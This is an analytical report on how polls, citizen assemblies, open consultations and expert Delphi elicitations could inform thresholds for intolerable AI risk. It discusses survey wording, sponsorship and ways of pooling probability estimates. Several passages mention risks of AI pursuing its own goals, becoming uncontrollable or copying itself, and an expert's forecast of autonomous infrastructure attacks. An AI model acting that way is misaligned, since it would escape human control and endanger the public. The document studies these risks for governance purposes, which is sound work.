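The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question is easy to agree with, since someone who thinks the danger is remote may still be somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The answers help in choosing which harms a threshold should cover first, but they don't provide a limit for either.

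Quinnipiac did ask about a kind of trade-off, and found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed this. The pollster did not specify how strict the standards would be or how much they would slow development, so people could favour both caution and progress without deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

It isn't clear how much the warnings changed people's minds. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, based on a poll conducted on 18–21 September. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March. The warnings were about catastrophe, so they may have raised fear of it without changing opinions about everyday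 uses. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought the industry leaders believed what they were saying, and 26% thought the statements were marketing. If fear rises and falls with the news, regulators would be unwise to base a long-term limit on a single month's polling.

### Who gains and who loses

Starr treated the benefits of a technology as a single sum, but people also care who receives them. Social Europe describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 advanced economies, which researchers at four European and Korean institutions ran between 2024 and 2025. They asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers, and varied the other effects described alongside the job losses.

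Support for strict rules was highest when the firms made no extra profit from the job losses. It was lower when their profits rose, and lowest when the losses came with new jobs. This pattern held across the political spectrum, though people on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right. When new jobs were expected, only people on the left still wanted at least moderate rules, and only just.

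People may support strict rules less when new jobs appear because the total harm is smaller, not because of who bears it. But support also fell, though by less, when firms made more profit. A smaller harm can't explain that drop, because workers lost their jobs either way. People seem to dislike a loss that benefits nobody, even when they wouldn't benefit themselves.

This is awkward for a risk threshold, which normally states a probability and a severity but not who gains. The public might tolerate a certain chance of mass unemployment only if the gains reached the people who lost their jobs. For harms of this kind, a regulator might do better to attach conditions, such as compensation for displaced workers, than to look for one acceptable level of risk.

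### Other countries

SARA surveyed only Australians, and Gillespie and colleagues found Australians the least likely of all the nationalities in their own survey to believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People in a country with higher hopes for AI might well accept the 1% risk rather than a 50-year delay.

Some attitudes vary by country. In the 11-country survey, around 60% of people in Italy and South Korea wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, compared with more than 80% in Britain. Support for strict workplace rules was highest in Britain and the United States, and tended to be lower in South Korea, Denmark and Norway. The researchers suggest that people may worry less about losing a job where unemployment insurance is generous. Views on a pause were more alike across the six countries in the Politico poll, with six points between the most and least cautious.

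Both surveys covered only wealthy countries, so they don't measure opinion in India, Nigeria or Brazil. It would be hard even to guess whether people in poorer countries would accept more or less risk, because they may have more to gain from cheap medical advice or tutoring but also more to lose from a disaster. A limit on a model used worldwide would affect them too.

Tolerance also varies with temperament. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily opinion survey, asked people how willing they were in general to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. A limit set at the national average would therefore expose cautious people to more risk than they would choose.

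### Small probabilities

A survey's answer format can limit which probabilities people can express. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed American voters in October 2023 about how likely they thought each of 18 large-scale risks from AI was, using a slider from 0% to 100% with marks every 20 points. For someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, the only sensible answer is zero. If they move the slider at all, perhaps to show that they think the danger is real, they record a probability at least a hundred times higher than the one they believe.

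Offering ranges has a similar effect. The audience at a Harvard event chose from a set of probability ranges, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists this format among several reasons why their estimates were far higher than those of AI researchers.

Yes-or-no questions avoid numbers but don't measure how large people think the risk is. Roy Morgan (2025) found that 25% of Australians agreed in October 2025 that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. One person who agreed might have meant a 1 in a million chance and another a 50% chance. Verbal scales such as Public First's are a compromise, but people disagree about what "moderate" means, and an extinction risk that an aviation regulator would consider outrageous might seem very small to someone else.

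Survey designers have some ways to make it easier for the public to help set limits on rare catastrophes. They can use a logarithmic scale, on which each step is ten times less likely than the last, or describe a probability as a number of people in a stadium or a city. SARA supplied the probabilities and asked people only to choose between outcomes, so they didn't have to estimate anything. People still have to grasp that 0.5% is a tenth of 5%, which most people probably can. Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million is much harder, and safety limits in nuclear power and aviation are in that range.

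### Wording

The way a question offers a choice may matter as much as the way it presents the numbers. This is clearest in polls about the pace of AI development, because so many organisations have run them. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled Americans in October 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Resolve Political Monitor polled Australians (Vietnamese broadcaster VOV, *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*). Older American examples are a 2025 Axios Harris poll (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025) and a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*).

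| Poll | Choice | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA, Australia, 2025 | Ten-year delay that cuts catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% support | Noetel |
| Resolve, Australia, 2026 | Several, including slowing down and pausing | 31% slow down, 10% pause | VOV |
| Axios Harris, US, 2025 | Get AI right even if slower, or move fast with some errors | 77% slower, 23% faster | The Daily Beast |
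| AI Policy Institute, US, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Vox |
| Politico, US, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | Four options | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC, US, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

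In Australia, 80% of SARA's respondents supported a ten-year delay when told it would cut the risk by nine-tenths, but only 41% of Resolve's chose slowing down or pausing when asked about the pace of AI in general. The polls used different samples, perhaps a year apart, but concern about AI seems to have grown in that time, which should have raised Resolve's figure. The most likely explanation for the gap is that SARA's respondents accepted the premise that a delay would work, though nobody knows whether it would. The 80% is therefore evidence about how people value safety if a delay works, and a poor guide to whether they want one.

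The results of the American polls depend a lot on whether people can choose something milder than a stop. Quinnipiac found that 77% favoured stopping or slowing down, but most of them wanted only to slow down. Politico made respondents choose between a pause and carrying on, and just under half chose the pause.

The Safe AI Campaign, an Australian group, found the same effect within a single survey. Its *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a poll of 2,010 Australians, conducted in January 2026 with quotas and weighting. A balanced approach to regulation was the most popular answer when it was offered. When it was not, 69% chose strict rules, according to Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (2026). SARA's survey also had no option for people who expected the government to get the balance about right. In that survey, 74% feared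 that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

A middle option lets people avoid a decision that a regulator will eventually have to make. Removing it shows which way the undecided lean, but not how strongly anyone holds their answer. The fairest practice is to ask the question with and without a middle option and publish both results, as the Safe AI Campaign did.

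### Who pays for the poll

Organisations that campaign on AI safety commission a fair number of these surveys. Roy Morgan ran its 2023 poll on extinction with the Campaign for AI Safety. The campaign's coordinator, Nik Samoylov, used the finding that one in five Australians anticipated such a risk to argue that the government had no time to delay regulation. A fund from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI catastrophe a top priority, paid for SARA's 2024 round. Sponsors like these can influence results without being dishonest, through the questions they choose and the findings they put in the headline.

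Organisations that publish surveys can also have an interest in AI adoption. Gillespie and colleagues published their study with KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, and devote much of it to trust and the conditions for adoption.

Comparing sponsored polls with independent ones helps show whether sponsors influenced the results. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Three years later AP-NORC, which has no position on AI to promote, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The questions differ, but the results are similar enough that sponsors probably didn't invent the public's wish for caution. SARA's figures on how much risk people would accept can't be checked this way, because neither AP-NORC nor Quinnipiac asked people to put a number on it.

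## Citizen panels and open consultations

People who answer a poll about AI may have thought about the question for only a few seconds, and they usually have to pick from answers the pollster wrote. Citizen panels and open consultations each avoid one of these problems. A citizen panel gives a small group, usually chosen by lot, time to learn about a subject and debate it before reaching a view. An open consultation lets anyone take part and propose their own ideas. Both can help show which limits people want and why, but neither is a good way to measure how much risk a whole population would accept.

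### How a citizen panel works

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full details of how an assembly was run in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex. The organisers wrote to all of them, asking people to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and inviting them to volunteer for four days of meetings. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available, and the organisers chose 40 of those.

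People who volunteer for four days of discussion about AI differ from people who don't. To correct for this, the organisers used a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. They used the same method to replace anyone who dropped out.

| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
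|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Places themselves on the right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery reduced the gaps in location and politics but overcorrected the gap in education. It could only adjust for traits that the organisers recorded. Of the people who got a letter, 2.5% volunteered, and weighting cannot supply the views of those who did not volunteer because they were not interested in AI or worked at weekends.

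The 40 members spent the first day learning how AI works from a talk by Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and a discussion with two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals in small groups, debated them together, voted where they disagreed and edited the final wording.

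A citizen panel's vote is weak evidence of the size of a majority in the wider public. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 is compatible with an evenly divided country. Members also become less typical of the public as they learn about the subject. In the Swiss assembly, they reported a more favourable view of AI, on average, at the end than at the start.

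Panels are held to find out what ordinary people might think if they had time to study a question, and why. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of British and foreign research, distinguishes surveys, which describe a population, from deliberation, which produces informed and reasoned conclusions. It cites a member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, an earlier British panel, who thought it uncontroversial to use biometrics to get money out of a bank but saw different issues when the police use the same technology to identify people in the street. A regulator could use that remark to set a limit on uses, which would be hard to do from a survey percentage.

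The Swiss members came close to setting such a limit. Their preamble adopts the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but they didn't turn this into a rule. Their 20 or so proposals include a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a levy on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

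The assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control. This is a little surprising, because 63% of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 59% were as concerned about job losses. The 40 assembly members may have worried less about loss of control than the questionnaire respondents did, or found it harder to write a proposal about. They may also have heard less about it, since the opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

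### Who chooses the experts

Critics object that organisers can steer a panel's conclusions by choosing the question and the speakers. The Swiss assembly is open to this objection because the EPFL AI Center helped pay for it and supplied its main expert, and the members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL as one example.

However, a separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions, and in an exit survey the members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. The public also already trusted universities on AI far more than companies. Among those who answered the questionnaire, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes, against 10% for technology companies. The request for research money may simply reflect that trust.

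Learning more about AI doesn't always make people more favourable to it. Field Reid and colleagues report that Britons with a degree who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to think facial recognition beneficial. This weakens the suspicion that briefing a panel will inevitably make its members favour AI. The choice of topics could still bias them, because even members who can judge whether a talk seemed fair can't easily notice a subject that nobody raised. For a panel on catastrophic risk, it would help if specialists who disagree about that risk wrote the briefing together.

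### What organisers have asked panels to decide

Britain had an early citizen panel on AI in autumn 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI, a small group of ordinary people chosen by lot. The panel followed the AI Fringe, a programme of events held around the summit. Its members asked for a global body to govern AI and for training to help people adapt to changes in work, among other things.

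Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) lists what happened over the next three months. The organisers wrote a policy brief on involving the public, two panel members spoke at a digital ethics conference held by the trade body techUK, and the panel's views went into a report on the Fringe. At an event in March 2024, Connected by Data concluded that the panel was "still having a ripple effect" on policy discussions. None of this is a government decision, so the panel is better evidence that ordinary people can follow the subject than that governments will act on their conclusions.

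Later public events in Britain covered other subjects. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a government-supported public dialogue about the skills people will need. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) in Swansea was about work and skills in Wales.

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a one-day event in spring 2026, was broader. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes it as a stakeholder assembly. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They were not chosen by lot, so their conclusions can't be taken as public opinion. Participants asked for conditions on particular uses, such as a legal requirement that any private company's access to Scottish health data benefit the public. They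 also urged the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

Some panels have dealt with limits directly, though on a much smaller scale than frontier AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 29 residents chosen by lot spent about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026 writing guidelines for the county's own use of AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has small groups judge specific AI tools used in public services. Its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* covers 144 people in 18 groups. Running many groups is useful for setting thresholds too, because organisers can check whether separate groups reach similar conclusions or whether one persuasive member swung the result.

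These are easier tasks than setting a limit on catastrophic risk. People can picture a county office using AI to answer letters, and the county can change what it does. Xiyue (2026) favours citizens' assemblies but argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that believing in deliberation doesn't settle which questions about AI they suit. A panel could reasonably judge how much risk from frontier AI to accept if experts supplied the estimates and explained how uncertain those were, but no organiser asked any of these panels to do so.

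### How an open consultation works

The largest open consultation in which people could propose limits on AI took place before the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where companies were due to present the thresholds they had promised in Seoul. Make.org, a French organisation that runs online consultations, hosted the consultation from September to early November 2024 with several French institutions and The Future Society.

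Anyone could submit a proposal in answer to the question "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" and vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. Make.org's report of the same name (2024) records 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each. Participants submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org validated 502.

Make.org then sorted the proposals by their votes. A proposal counted as agreed if more than 60% of voters were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. Make.org set aside proposals that over 60% opposed or on which over 40% were neutral. To exclude borderline cases, its analysts tightened the criteria to over 63% in favour for agreed proposals, and to under 55% in favour and over 20% against for controversial ones. They then grouped similar proposals, which gave 15 popular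 ideas and 9 controversial ones.

Several popular ideas were about limiting AI. One, which combined 27 proposals, was to restrict it to specific uses and sectors. People wanted to keep AI out of some parts of education, recruitment and the arms industry, but were happier with it in medical research. Another idea, to monitor AI's growth and keep it under human control, had 86% agreement. The closest idea to an intolerable risk threshold came under the heading of environmental damage, where people suggested halting AI development if it became too harmful, but didn't define "too harmful".

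"Stop the use of AI" was among the controversial ideas, though controversial proposals could have more supporters than opponents. In the published results of *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 44% agreed with a proposal to ban AI outright and 38% disagreed, so 54% of the non-neutral votes favored a ban. Make.org looks for common ground because it sees shared ideas as the best way to handle disagreement. That is a sensible aim for a summit, but the method will tend to push aside any strict limit on which voters are evenly split.

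### What the votes can show

Open consultations are good for finding ideas, including ones their organisers didn't expect. The consultation question assumed that AI would go ahead and could serve the public good, but people proposed a ban anyway. A pollster writing the options might not have included a ban.

The percentages are much less useful, because the participants selected themselves. People over 55 cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the French population that Make.org used for comparison, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. Analysts could reweight for age, but they couldn't correct for the likelihood that people with strong feelings about AI were keener to take part. Adding more voters with the same mix of people would make the percentages more precise without reducing this bias.

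The number of proposals is also a poor guide to public support. Using AI to simplify paperwork drew the most proposals (56), but the idea was controversial. One of those proposals split voters evenly, with 43% for and 43% against.

Voters also judged each proposal separately, so someone could support both AI for medical diagnosis and a ban on AI. Setting a threshold requires weighing such proposals against each other, so the trade-off questions in surveys, despite their faults, come closer to what a regulator needs.

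### Merging the public's answers with the experts'

Alongside the public consultation, The Future Society gathered views from more than 200 experts in universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The organisers had invited them in September 2024 to comment on subjects relevant to the summit. One submission, *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024), contained advice from an American think tank on trust in AI and international cooperation on safety.

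Citizens had voted and experts had written submissions, so there was no common scale, and the organisers had to use editorial judgement to combine the two. They grouped the results under five priorities, each with specific actions for the summit: global governance, shared safety standards, education, the environment, and AI for public-interest purposes. The safety standards priority included a report card on whether companies keep their commitments, and "clear thresholds" for oversight.

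Thresholds don't appear among the citizens' 15 popular ideas, so they more likely came from the experts. A single submission could have a lot of influence. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems without exposing private data, says in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that its submission inspired four of the recommended actions, including the report card. Experts are well placed to turn a general wish for control into a workable mechanism. But once the organisers had merged the tracks, they could present the whole package as the work of over 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, and readers could easily mistake thresholds for a popular demand. The votes show support for regulation and human control, but not whether people would want these in the form of a risk threshold.

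### What the summit did with the findings

The summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025. The joint statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, stresses the public interest and narrowing digital divides. It sets no thresholds or red lines. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

Some of the summit's initiatives resemble those the consultation's organisers had recommended, which were a leaderboard ranking AI models by environmental efficiency, a task force on jobs and a shared public resource for AI. The summit produced an energy leaderboard, observatories to study AI's effects on work, and Current AI, a body to fund AI in the public interest. It is hard to tell whether the consultation led to any of these, since the French government had its own reasons to want them.

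Its recommendations on safety did worse. Euronews (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the declaration weak and said it didn't address security threats. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes industry and investors looking for business while other participants seemed to be at a separate summit, with side events on the loss of human control. One official-level discussion did cover thresholds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had recently run its own consultation on thresholds, and Britain's AI Security Institute convened experts from AI companies, non-profits, the nuclear industry and aviation.

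### The ranking that put red lines first

On the second day of the summit, 61 people at a civil society side event proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed the proposals into 15 priorities, then ten. Later in February they asked organisations to rank the ten, and 44 responded.

In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) gave each item ten points for every first place, nine for every second place and so on, then averaged the points. Legally binding red lines scored highest (7.25), followed by independent audits of general-purpose AI (6.52), crisis plans (5.98) and whistleblower protection (5.27). Regular summits came last (3.16).

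Jeanmaire and colleagues describe the support for legally binding measures as "overwhelming consensus", which is too strong. A score of 7.25 corresponds to an average rank between third and fourth. The same average could also come from either general agreement or a split in which some groups put red lines first and others put them near the bottom. Red lines did score clearly higher than the other nine options among these 44 groups.

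The groups were anonymous, described themselves as civil society bodies, think tanks or academic institutions, and received the survey through civil society networks. Jeanmaire and colleagues accept that such a sample can't represent all of civil society, let alone the public. The item called for a ban on "certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems" that are incompatible with human rights, but it left out the hardest part, which was naming the systems. Groups that ranked it first may have been thinking of anything from police facial recognition to self-copying models. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal later in 2025, faced the same difficulty.

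### Whether governments listen

The Paris ranking came too late to affect the summit that prompted it, and Jeanmaire and colleagues addressed it to the next summit, in India, where they wanted working groups to define red lines and thresholds. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, argues that the summits generally work this way and the role of outside participants needs redesigning so that their involvement leads to action.

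In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Field Reid and colleagues warn that consulting people as a box-ticking exercise can damage trust in the eventual decision. If so, when a government asks the public where to set a risk limit and then ignores the answer, people may trust its decision less than if it had never asked.

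Supporters of public participation think the problem is how governments connect it to decisions. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for "docking points", places in the official process where leaders must hear and consider the conclusions of public deliberations. It cites climate policy as evidence that ordinary people can contribute to technical, global negotiations. Supporters hope to try the idea at the United Nations' new dialogue on AI governance and at the 2027 summit in Geneva.

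Giving citizen panels a formal place in a decision process would help only if someone in that process had the power to act on their advice. Snohomish County asked its residents about its own use of AI and can adopt their guidelines itself. No government has that much control over frontier AI, and a summit can't bind the companies or countries that attend. A national regulator with power over model releases would be better placed to convene a panel on risk thresholds, particularly if it had to publish its reasons whenever it set a looser limit than the panel did.

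## Asking experts how likely and how severe the harms are

A citizen panel needs to know how large a risk is before it can judge whether the risk is worth running. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes. There are no past AI-assisted pandemics to count, so researchers have to ask specialists for their judgement. Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting such judgements systematically, so that other people can compare them and check the reasons behind them.

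The practice is much older than today's AI. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an early Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The experts had estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production.

### How an elicitation works

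The organisers start by deciding who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues, who used their five-level severity scale in a Delphi study, accepted people with at least two years' work on AI risk or at least three substantive contributions to research or policy. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. Other organisers also recruit superforecasters, who made the best predictions in forecasting tournaments studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026). Superforecasters know less than specialists about how a harm might happen, but have more practice at making numerical estimates from incomplete evidence.

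Next, the organisers define the outcome precisely enough that anyone can tell afterwards whether it happened. A precise definition can miss what people care about, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows. In May and June 2026 the institute asked experts how likely it was that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50%. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This looks like the kind of event the question was about, but it didn't count because the models had already been released.

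For each risk, Saeri and colleagues then had the experts spread 100 points over the five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each one was. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe", reasoning that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare were spreading quickly and could shut whole groups out of economic life. Asking only for the most likely level would not have distinguished this expert from one who also thought "substantial" most likely but put ten points on "catastrophic".

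After each round, the organisers share the results. In the Delphi study, experts could see charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest. The comments also help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert predicted that by 2030 models could do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work unaided and mount sustained attacks on infrastructure, while another argued that AI has no goals of its own. More rounds won't settle that dispute, but an expert who has misread a definition can correct their answer in a later round.

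Experts can then change their answers. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the experts' previous answers to save them time, which probably also made them less likely to change those answers. When answers converge, experts may have learned something or drifted towards the majority, and it is hard to tell which from the numbers.

### Pooling the answers

Finally, the organisers combine the experts' answers into one estimate, which can depend heavily on the method they use. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, and the regulator's limit is 2%. The median is 1%, which is within the limit, but the mean is about 11%, which is well above it.

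| Way of combining | Result | Result if the last expert says 10% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five and take the fifth root) | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% | 1% |

The risk is more than five times the limit when calculated from the mean of the experts' answers, but half the limit when calculated from the median of the same answers.

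There are good arguments for both the mean and the median. If every expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 50% contributes ten percentage points. But a single careless or campaigning expert can move the mean a long way while barely changing the median. The lone pessimist may be a crank or the only person in the group who understands a particular danger. A regulator can't tell which from a pooled figure, so the organisers should publish the full spread of answers.

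In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A report could honestly give the researchers' estimate as 1 in 20 or about 1 in 6, depending on which figure it used.

Means have an advantage over medians when each expert divides 100 points among severity levels, because the means always add up to 100. If three experts each put all their points on a different level, the median for every level is zero, which makes no sense as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so their figures are not directly comparable.

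### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, included Noetel, who also reported the SARA survey of the Australian public. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

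A catastrophe is the top level of the study's severity scale: more than a million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or an intangible harm the researchers placed at the same level. Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

Every estimate was lower under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual, but five stayed above 10%. Three of these were 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, and environmental harm) and two were 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). No estimate was below 5%. The table gives the estimates for five risks that had high figures under business as usual.

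| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Each of these percentages covers every kind of harm, though it is easy to misread as the chance of mass death. The experts gave one distribution per risk, so a regulator can't work out how much of each figure is about deaths. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, is enough to count. The researchers had raised the financial bar from $10 billion after a pilot because some existing losses already exceeded $10 billion every year. The 12% for environmental harm is much easier to believe as the chance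 of costly damage than as the chance of a million deaths.

Combining the risks into one probability would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reasoning because they never asked for a combined probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself.

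The list of five risks that stayed above 10% also deserves little weight. The estimate for environmental harm was 12%, but only 34 experts claimed expertise in it. Even with 80 experts, the 95% interval for power centralisation under business as usual ran from 12.1% to 24.8%, so the environmental estimate is not clearly above 10%. The researchers treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not as an objective limit.

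MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". British nuclear policy supports this. A 10% chance over five years is about 1 in 50 a year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 2,000 times lower. Even if only one in a hundred of the predicted catastrophes killed that many people, the risk would be 20 times the limit. But the limit applies to a single nuclear site, while the experts were judging every AI system in the world, and the comparison depends on how accurate their estimates are.

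### Who took part, and who left

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. That is a respectable rate for a long questionnaire, but the 58 who dropped out may have had different views from those who stayed.

The geography is a bigger limitation. Of the 211 people whose region the study records, 79% were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Only nine people worked for a frontier AI company. A regulator can learn a lot from this kind of panel about what Western academics and policy researchers think, but it includes few people who know how AI might cause harm in Lagos or Dhaka, and few who build the models.

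Selection may also have pushed the estimates up. The team invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Up to 109 others came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. People who volunteer to assess AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Each person also rated only their own field, so the people rating cyber attacks, for example, were largely those whose careers depend on cyber attacks being important.

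A separate question gives a partial check, because every expert could choose from all the risks. When asked to pick the three that concerned them most, 26.8% of experts chose weapons and cyber attacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. These three also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. No risk was chosen by close to a majority, so the experts' priorities were fairly scattered.

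### What safeguards could achieve

Saeri and colleagues kept "pragmatic mitigations" vague because they thought a specific budget or list of policies would steer people's answers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system with inspectors. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore shows that experts think precautions would help, but not which ones.

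Uuk and colleagues' 2024 survey asked experts about 27 specific measures for reducing risk, but not about the probability of a catastrophe. More than 60% of the experts agreed with three measures in each of the survey's four risk areas: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Most also supported third-party thresholds, but on the assumption that they would be competently enforced.

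The experts were least confident about enforcement. They were nearly unanimous that a company can technically halt the development or deployment of a model, but many doubted that companies would. In their comments, the Delphi experts likewise named race pressures and the advantage of moving first as conditions that make the worst risks more likely. An intolerable risk threshold only reduces risk if development or deployment stops when a model crosses it, so an estimate that assumes companies will stop is too optimistic unless a law or regulator can make them.

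### Estimates of the largest catastrophes

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and months of argument did little to close the gap. The AI Impacts survey a year later had a median of 5%.

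Both predate the current generation of models, and neither separated how dangerous advanced AI would be from how soon it would arrive. Someone could give a low figure because they thought powerful AI would be safe or because they didn't expect it for decades.

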